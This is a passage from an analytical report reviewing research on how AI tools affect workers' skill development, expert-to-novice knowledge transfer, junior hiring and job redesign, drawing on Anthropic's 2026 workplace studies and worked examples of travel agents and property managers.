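Autor (2025) registered a plan, *AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers*, for up to 350 lawyers to complete drafting tasks twice, three months apart, with some using an AI drafting tool at work in between. Contractor and Reyes report that the tool improved the later unaided work of senior lawyers, but not that of juniors. If this holds in other professions, AI could widen the gap between what experts and beginners can do alone, even while it makes the work they produce with AI more similar.

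Competitive programmers show a comparable split. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) tracks 10,419 users of a practice website from 2018 to 2025. Those whose practice showed stronger signs of AI replacing their own work improved more slowly, except for people on the rosters of major contests. This may be because contestants expect a test without AI and so have a reason to keep learning, or because the contests select people who learn well with any tool.

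### Freelancers who correct AI's work

A worker may also have to check AI's output instead of choosing how to use it. *From Producing to Validating* (Rajpal, 2026) argues that this is happening to freelancers. Clients who once paid for an article now generate a draft themselves and pay a writer less to correct it. The writer then spends the day fixing AI's mistakes and gets less practice at writing.

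Rajpal cites translation as a precedent. As machine translation improved, many translators moved from translating texts to correcting machine drafts, known as *post-editing*. Agencies pay less for post-editing than for translating from scratch, although correcting a fluent but inaccurate draft can take more care. Most online freelancers don't even have professional associations that publish recommended rates, as translators did.

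Rajpal expects the loss to compound. Lower pay leaves freelancers less time to learn anything beyond what the next job requires, which makes them easier to replace when AI agents can do the correcting as well.

This short workshop position paper is mostly argument, and its evidence for lower pay is much better than its evidence for lost ability. Its new evidence comes from an unfinished interview study, but the paper doesn't say how many freelancers were interviewed or quote any of them. The rest comes from other research, which found that demand for freelancers fell after ChatGPT's release and that people pay less for work done with AI even when the quality is the same. Rajpal reports no measurement of any freelancer's skill, or of whether translators got worse at translating after years of post-editing.

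The translation case raises a difficulty for Autor and Thompson's theory, in which pay falls because more people can do the remaining work. Post-editors seem to earn less because clients believe the work is easy, even where it isn't. A task-removal exercise would not detect this cause of lower pay, because the skill the job requires may not have fallen.

### How know-how passes from experts to beginners

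So far this section has covered people learning alone, with or without a tool, but many people learn a job from a more experienced colleague. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2026) models what happens to that kind of learning when machines take over beginners' tasks. It concerns tacit knowledge, which people can use but can't fully put into words, and which beginners pick up by working beside someone who has it.

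In the model, everyone is a novice for one period and an expert for the next. An expert with skill q needs N routine tasks done, and machines can do I of them. Output is

q × m^I × h^(N−I)

where m is the productivity of machines and h the lower productivity of novices. Each task left to people takes one novice, so an expert who produces anything hires N − I of them. A novice ends up exactly as skilled as the expert they worked for. There are as many novices as experts, so only a fraction 1/(N − I) of experts can have any, and in equilibrium these are the most skilled.

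Suppose there are ten tasks and machines can do five. Each expert hires five novices, and all novices learn from the best 20% of experts. If machines can then do a sixth task, each expert hires only four novices, so the best 20% teach four-fifths of them. The other fifth still have jobs, but with slightly less skilled experts who previously had no novices. Because their teachers are worse, these novices will later be worse teachers too.

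Output rises at first, because machines do the sixth task better than novices did and because more experts can now produce. Growth then slows. If skill follows a Pareto distribution, in which a few people are far ahead of everyone else, the model's equilibrium condition implies that skill multiplies in each generation by

(N − I)^(1/α)

where a larger α means fewer outstanding experts. With α equal to 3, growth per generation falls from 71% to 59% when machines take over the sixth task. These numbers only illustrate the mechanism, and are not a forecast.

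In the model, novices would pay to stay with the best experts, but they have no savings and can't borrow against future earnings. They can only offer their labour, which is worth less to the expert once a machine can do the task, so the market doesn't correct the problem.

Automation can also have the opposite effect. If it reduces supervision enough for each expert to run one and a half times as many projects, each expert in the example would hire six novices instead of five, and more people would learn from the best. Ide thinks the weaker employment of junior workers in exposed jobs fits the pessimistic case better so far. But those data don't show whom the affected juniors later worked for, and the evidence that graduates are joining smaller, less prestigious firms is only anecdotal.

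The best-supported part of the model is that beginners learn from being near experts. Ide cites a study of a large American company in which younger engineers who sat with experienced colleagues received more feedback and later wrote better code. The main model's assumption that novices can learn only from their expert is weaker. Contractor and Reyes's students learned from an AI's explanations, so AI might replace some of a mentor's teaching, though probably less of what beginners have to learn by watching.

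### What this means for travel agents and property managers

A travel agent who hands all trip planning to Claude gets no practice in planning. None of these studies tested a change that large. The Polish doctors still did nearly half of their examinations without AI, and even their decline may have had other causes. Planning skill would probably fade after years without use, but we can only guess how fast, and whether a few weeks of practice would restore it.

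New travel agents are the more worrying case because they would never have learned to plan a trip. The programming and school experiments measured this kind of loss, but only over an hour or a few lessons. An agent who has never worked out a rail connection may also be slow to notice when Claude allows only ten minutes to change stations. Asking Claude to explain its choices would probably help, if the agency allows time for it.

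The removal exercise leaves property managers with a more skilled job, but it doesn't show how anyone would learn to do that job. If trainees used to learn what a building costs to run by keeping its accounts, Claude is taking over a task that also trained them. A manager who has never kept the accounts might accept a repair bill that a predecessor would have questioned, and would know less about the building's costs when negotiating with a lender.

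But not every routine task teaches something. Ide's main model assumes they all do, though an extension drops that assumption. Copying rents from one form to another probably teaches a trainee very little after the first week. For tasks like this, the effect on skill depends on how the trainee spends the hours Claude saves. A company could send trainees to board meetings with a senior manager, where they would see the negotiating they will later have to do. It could also decide it no longer needs trainees, and in ten years it would have to hire its senior managers from companies that had kept their trainees.

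## What workers and employers report about redesigned jobs

Some employers already face this choice about trainees. In 2026 Anthropic published three studies of how jobs are changing as people use Claude: a survey of Claude users in June, a study of its own staff in October, and interviews at 58 customer companies in November. People in these studies describe what they now do at work, whereas the task-removal exercise relied on inferences from lists of tasks. But Anthropic sells Claude, and nearly everyone it asked uses Claude or works for the company.

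### What Claude users say about their own work

The June survey, which Anthropic calls the Economic Index Survey, covers about 9,700 people and leaves out anyone with fewer than five Claude sessions in the weeks it sampled. About 30% of respondents worked in computing, compared with 4% of American workers, and only 12% were women. The percentages therefore describe regular Claude users, many of them programmers, and may differ greatly from those for workers in general.

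Respondents estimated what share of their tasks AI could already do entirely on its own. Those with at least 15 years' experience gave estimates about 10 percentage points lower than those in their first year of work. Respondents said AI lacks judgement and the ability to manage people, and the more experienced group gave more weight to managing people, which fits their lower estimates.

Anthropic suggests that experienced workers have built up knowledge that is hard for AI to copy. They may also just do different tasks from newer workers. A first-year property manager probably does more of the record-keeping and one with twenty years' experience more of the negotiating, though O*NET lists the same tasks for both. In that case, AI would be taking the simpler part of the occupation's work. But the survey results could also mean that experienced people overrate the difficulty of their work.

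Most respondents (68%) said they learn more with AI, and 57% said it has made their skills more valuable. People who delegated more of their sessions to Claude were more likely to say their skills had become more valuable, but no more or less likely to say they were learning more.

This survey result seems to conflict with the experiment in which programmers who had AI write all their code did badly on a quiz afterwards. Both results could be right, because a programmer can learn to direct an agent, or pick up the basics of a new field, while getting worse at writing code. The survey measured only people's beliefs about themselves, and Anthropic acknowledges that it does not rule out a loss of skill. People may not notice such a loss until they have to work without Claude.

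More than a third of respondents thought their responsibilities were likely to change significantly within a year. Only 10% thought they were likely to lose their own job, but over a third thought a junior colleague had more than a 60% chance of losing theirs. Their view of junior colleagues' prospects is much more pessimistic than American payroll records on young workers would suggest.

Young people outside Anthropic's survey are worried too. *An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) cites a survey by the recruitment company iCIMS in which 51% of Generation Z respondents called AI the greatest threat to their job security. Neither survey shows whether employers have changed what junior staff do.

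### Agents and junior staff at Anthropic

Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) studied their own employer in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*. According to Dominguez (2026), in *The Agent Workforce Kit*, they used personnel records, logs of AI agents' activity, calendars and the scorecards managers fill in after job interviews, and spoke to 17 employees.

By August 2026, the agents that employees work with interactively logged six hours for every hour an employee worked. This ratio doesn't show what share of the work agents do. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that agents spent 80% of the time in Claude sessions waiting for someone to reply. If the six hours include that waiting, agents were active for about 1.2 hours per employee hour. An agent's hour is also hard to compare with a person's, since in an hour an agent might finish a day's programming or produce something nobody uses.

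Employees now spend more of their effort on supervision. The share of interactive Claude sessions devoted to "meta-work", such as monitoring agents, rose from 10% to 22%. In an April 2026 staff survey reported by the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网, *Anthropic报告*, 2026), a fifth of respondents said they had gone from doing tasks themselves to managing several copies of Claude. One engineer compared it to looking after children who all need equal attention.

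Supervising agents can be harder or easier than the work it replaces. Recognizing that an agent's plan will fail takes a lot of software knowledge, but telling the agent to continue doesn't. Employees also have to choose what to check, because reading everything their agents write would take half the working week, even for non-technical staff.

Anthropic's hiring managers now emphasize autonomy and judgement more, relative to technical knowledge and the ability to carry out the work. They seem to think the harder part of the job stays with people. The removal exercise could easily give the opposite result for the same jobs, because technical knowledge usually comes with years of schooling and good judgement often does not.

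Since early 2025, juniors have fallen from 27% to 9% of Anthropic's new technical hires, and from 21% to 14% of all its technical staff. But Token Runner's *The Missing Junior* (2026) points out that the company also tripled in size and hires more technical staff than before. Technical staff fell from 61% to 56% of all employees. If all these changes cover the same period, about 13 of every 100 employees at the start were junior technical staff. For each of those 100 employees there would now be three, and about 24 of the 300 would be junior technical staff, so their number would have grown even as their share shrank. Prospects for new applicants look worse, because advertisements for junior posts have fallen sharply since December 2025.

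*How AI Is Reshaping Work* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026) reports that about a third of managers in machine learning and a fifth of those in software engineering say they are hiring fewer people because of AI. AI is probably only part of the reason companies prefer experienced people, since a fast-growing company with plenty of applicants may prefer them anyway.

Some technical work has also moved to people with no technical training. Between August 2025 and May 2026, non-technical employees increased their use of AI for coding from twice a month to 90 times a month. One salesperson spent three to four hours building a dashboard that would previously have taken engineers several days. This partly fits Autor and Thompson's theory. But the salesperson did not change occupations, so making a task easier to enter need not add workers to the occupation that used to do it or lower that occupation's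 pay.

A product design team used to write short pieces of text for Anthropic's website, including the greetings on Claude.ai. In spring 2026 it began using AI for this and moved on to writing instructions for Claude and tests of its behaviour. Anthropic is growing fast, so it can find new work for its writers much more easily than a travel agency that is losing customers.

Anthropic has an interest in how people read these results. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says AI Agents Cut Its Entry-Level Hiring* (2026) relays a Guardian article in which outside researchers questioned the study's motives and framing, shortly before an expected stock-market listing. Findings that staff write more code and close more sales are good advertising for Anthropic's product. The fall in junior hiring also matches a prediction by its chief executive. Axios' *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than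 apocalypse* (2026) recalls his warning that AI could wipe out half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. Personnel records are fairly reliable evidence of whom the company hired, but the claim that AI caused the change depends much more on Anthropic's interpretation.

### Which part of the job people kept at 58 companies

For *Working with AI*, Wilmers, Massenkoff and McCrory (2026) conducted 66 interviews outside Anthropic, at 58 American companies that use Claude, including law firms, manufacturers, trucking companies and start-ups. The report is unrelated to Microsoft's study of Copilot, which has the same title. According to Faisal (2026), in *AI Isn't Firing People Yet*, the researchers chose the companies for variety and stress that they are not a representative sample.

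Two-thirds of the companies said they were hiring less because of AI, but only two described laying people off because it had eliminated their positions. Neely (2026) reports in *AI's job impact is showing up in the hiring plan* that most of the reductions came from companies that expected to grow without adding staff, and about a third came from not replacing people who left. Ten companies hired more people because of AI, mainly to introduce the tools. Neely also notes that, outside the study, the finance chief of the software company ServiceNow told investors in October that efficiency gains let the company hire fewer people.

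*A社曝光了一份AI整顿职场魔幻实录* (2026), from the Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅网), gives the most detailed account of how individual jobs changed. The table sorts Huxiu's cases, and one from Neely, by which part of the work people kept. The last column is an inference from short descriptions.

| Workers | What AI does now | What people do now | Part kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Construction project managers | Collects progress from each site and writes the daily report | Discuss more important problems with clients | Harder |
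| Senior engineers at a consultancy | Much of the checking against technical standards | The rest of their engineering work | Probably harder |
| Junior lawyers | Writes first drafts of some documents | Review and revise the drafts with senior lawyers | Harder, with help |
| Document reviewers | Checks documents against approval rules | Complete reviews faster | Unclear |
| Product managers, designers, developers and testers | Helps one person do work from all four jobs | Handle more of a product's development alone | Both, in a broader job |
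| Sales and customer-support staff | Helps one person do work from several jobs | Stay with a customer from first contact onwards | Both, in a broader job |
| Junior analysts | Helps executives query the company's data themselves | The company decided it could do without them | Neither |

The construction managers are the closest match to Anthropic's property managers. They used to phone every site each morning and turn the answers into a report. An agent now does this, and they have time for client conversations they used to skip.

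The engineers were glad to stop checking designs against technical standards, which can be tedious and still take years of training. But a score based on schooling might rank this checking among their more skilled tasks, and the removal exercise would then classify their job as deskilled.

The document reviewers may have kept the easier part. Their employer wanted to double their output and cut the next year's planned hiring by more than 90%. Managers had trouble persuading staff to take on twice the work and considered offering gift cards as an incentive. Some reviewers now take two minutes on work that still takes others more than ten. The fast ones could be approving whatever the tool suggests, or they could be experts who spot errors immediately.

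None of these companies clearly did what the theory predicts for travel agents, which is to give the hard tasks to AI and hire less qualified people for the rest, though some may be preparing to. To replace an expert, a company often needs that expert to write the AI's instructions and judge its output, and one employee said that helping with such a project would be like building their own coffin.

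The interviews may also miss this pattern because the people it harms no longer work for the companies. Nine companies cut contracts with outside suppliers, including software developers, customer-service firms and lawyers. One financial company dropped more than a hundred overseas contractors who worked on data and software. Its own employees might look upskilled partly because the losses fell on people outside the company.

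The report describes one approach as moving people towards work that AI can't do yet, which Cawley (2026) uses as the headline of *The underlying approach was to shift people's jobs toward the tasks*. That work is harder than what construction managers gave up, but for Anthropic's travel agents it would be printing tickets and taking payments. The same policy can therefore improve one job and leave another with mostly routine tasks.

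Workers also have reasons to hide how their jobs have changed. Where interviewees said who gained from a use of AI, 55% of the uses raised the company's output, 19% cut its costs, and 7% directly benefited employees. 1% gave employees more time off. One executive found that staff would not disclose how much time AI saved them because they wanted to spend ten hours a week walking their dogs. A law firm assistant whose AI-drafted letters were better than colleagues' refused to share the method. An employer who redesigns a job from its official description may be redesigning work that staff stopped doing months ago.

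### Hiring less qualified staff for what remains

A travel agency whose staff keep only ticketing and payments could fill those posts with less-trained people and pay them less. The history of inventory clerks supports this prediction, but the company studies provide little evidence for it so far. Anthropic hired a smaller share of juniors, and most of the 58 companies cut hiring. When AI makes a task easier, these employers seem to give it to someone they already employ, such as a salesperson or an executive.

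One reason may be that less qualified staff can't tell when AI is wrong. At one of the 58 companies, the chief investment officer found that an AI-generated financial forecast used outdated assumptions. A beginner might have sent it to clients. An executive at another company considered a mediocre engineer using AI to be a public menace.

This option makes less sense for property managers, who are left with the harder part of their work. The owner of the buildings could still hire fewer assistants, because there would be less record-keeping.

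### Adding new skilled duties

The agency could instead give its agents more demanding work, such as helping customers whose flights have been cancelled or organising tours for large groups. Employers sometimes do this, as with the construction managers and Anthropic's design team. Each is a single case described from the company's side, and neither account includes whether pay rose with the new duties. The agency would also need work that customers will pay for and that nobody had time to do before.

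Property managers' new duties could be more of what they already do. An employer could let them prepare for each negotiation more carefully or assign each of them twice as many buildings. Both options raise the average skill of the job's tasks in the removal exercise, but the second gives managers no more time for each negotiation. At Anthropic, the median employee spends 20% more time in meetings than a year ago, so time saved by AI doesn't necessarily become time for concentrated work.

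### Merging jobs

An agency could also combine planning, sales and customer service in one post. The evidence for merging jobs is somewhat broader than for the other options. In the 58-company study, the most valued uses of AI often came with larger changes to roles. This fits Demirer and colleagues' model of coordination costs and Chin and Richmond's records of people working across occupations. But the companies rated the value themselves, and a company that has just reorganised a department has some reason to rate the result highly.

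Merging works badly when AI makes only one step easy. The operations director of a large law firm planned to build a recruitment dashboard with AI, but gave up because ready-made software costs $30 to $100 a month and someone would have had to maintain the home-made version. An equipment manufacturer found that AI could translate its product's interface into ten languages, but dropped the idea because it had no staff to help customers in those languages.

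Merging jobs could reverse the upskilling of property managers. If an assistant used to keep the records and the manager now keeps them with Claude, the manager's job gains a simple task and the assistant's job disappears. The average skill of the manager's tasks would fall, even though the company would use less labour for simple tasks overall.

### Keeping practice tasks for beginners

Some tasks are worth leaving with people because people learn from doing them. At one law firm among the 58 companies, AI writes the first draft of some legal documents, and the firm worried that juniors who had never written a draft would not be able to judge one. Juniors and seniors now revise the drafts together.

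The firm has not tested whether juniors learn as much this way. Experiments on learning with AI suggest that how much people learn depends on how much of the work they do themselves. A junior who looks for the mistakes before the senior points them out will probably learn more than one who watches. Training juniors this way also takes senior lawyers' time, which employers may be reluctant to spend when experienced people already have AI output to check.

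Informal teaching can disappear without anyone deciding to end it. In an earlier study of its own engineers, Anthropic quoted one who was sad that junior colleagues came with questions less often. Neely argues that the junior analysts learn what to question in the results by writing and defending queries. The executives who now run their own queries may get answers sooner, but the company has lost the people who were learning to spot bad answers. Neely expects a company that stops hiring juniors for five years to lack mid-level experts in ten, though no company has used these tools long enough to test that.

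A travel agency could have new agents plan a few trips themselves and then compare their plans with Claude's. A property company could have trainees keep one building's accounts for a year, long enough to see a winter heating bill and an unexpected repair. Both would cost more than letting Claude do the work, and a competitor could hire the trainee afterward, so each employer has a reason to leave the training to someone else.
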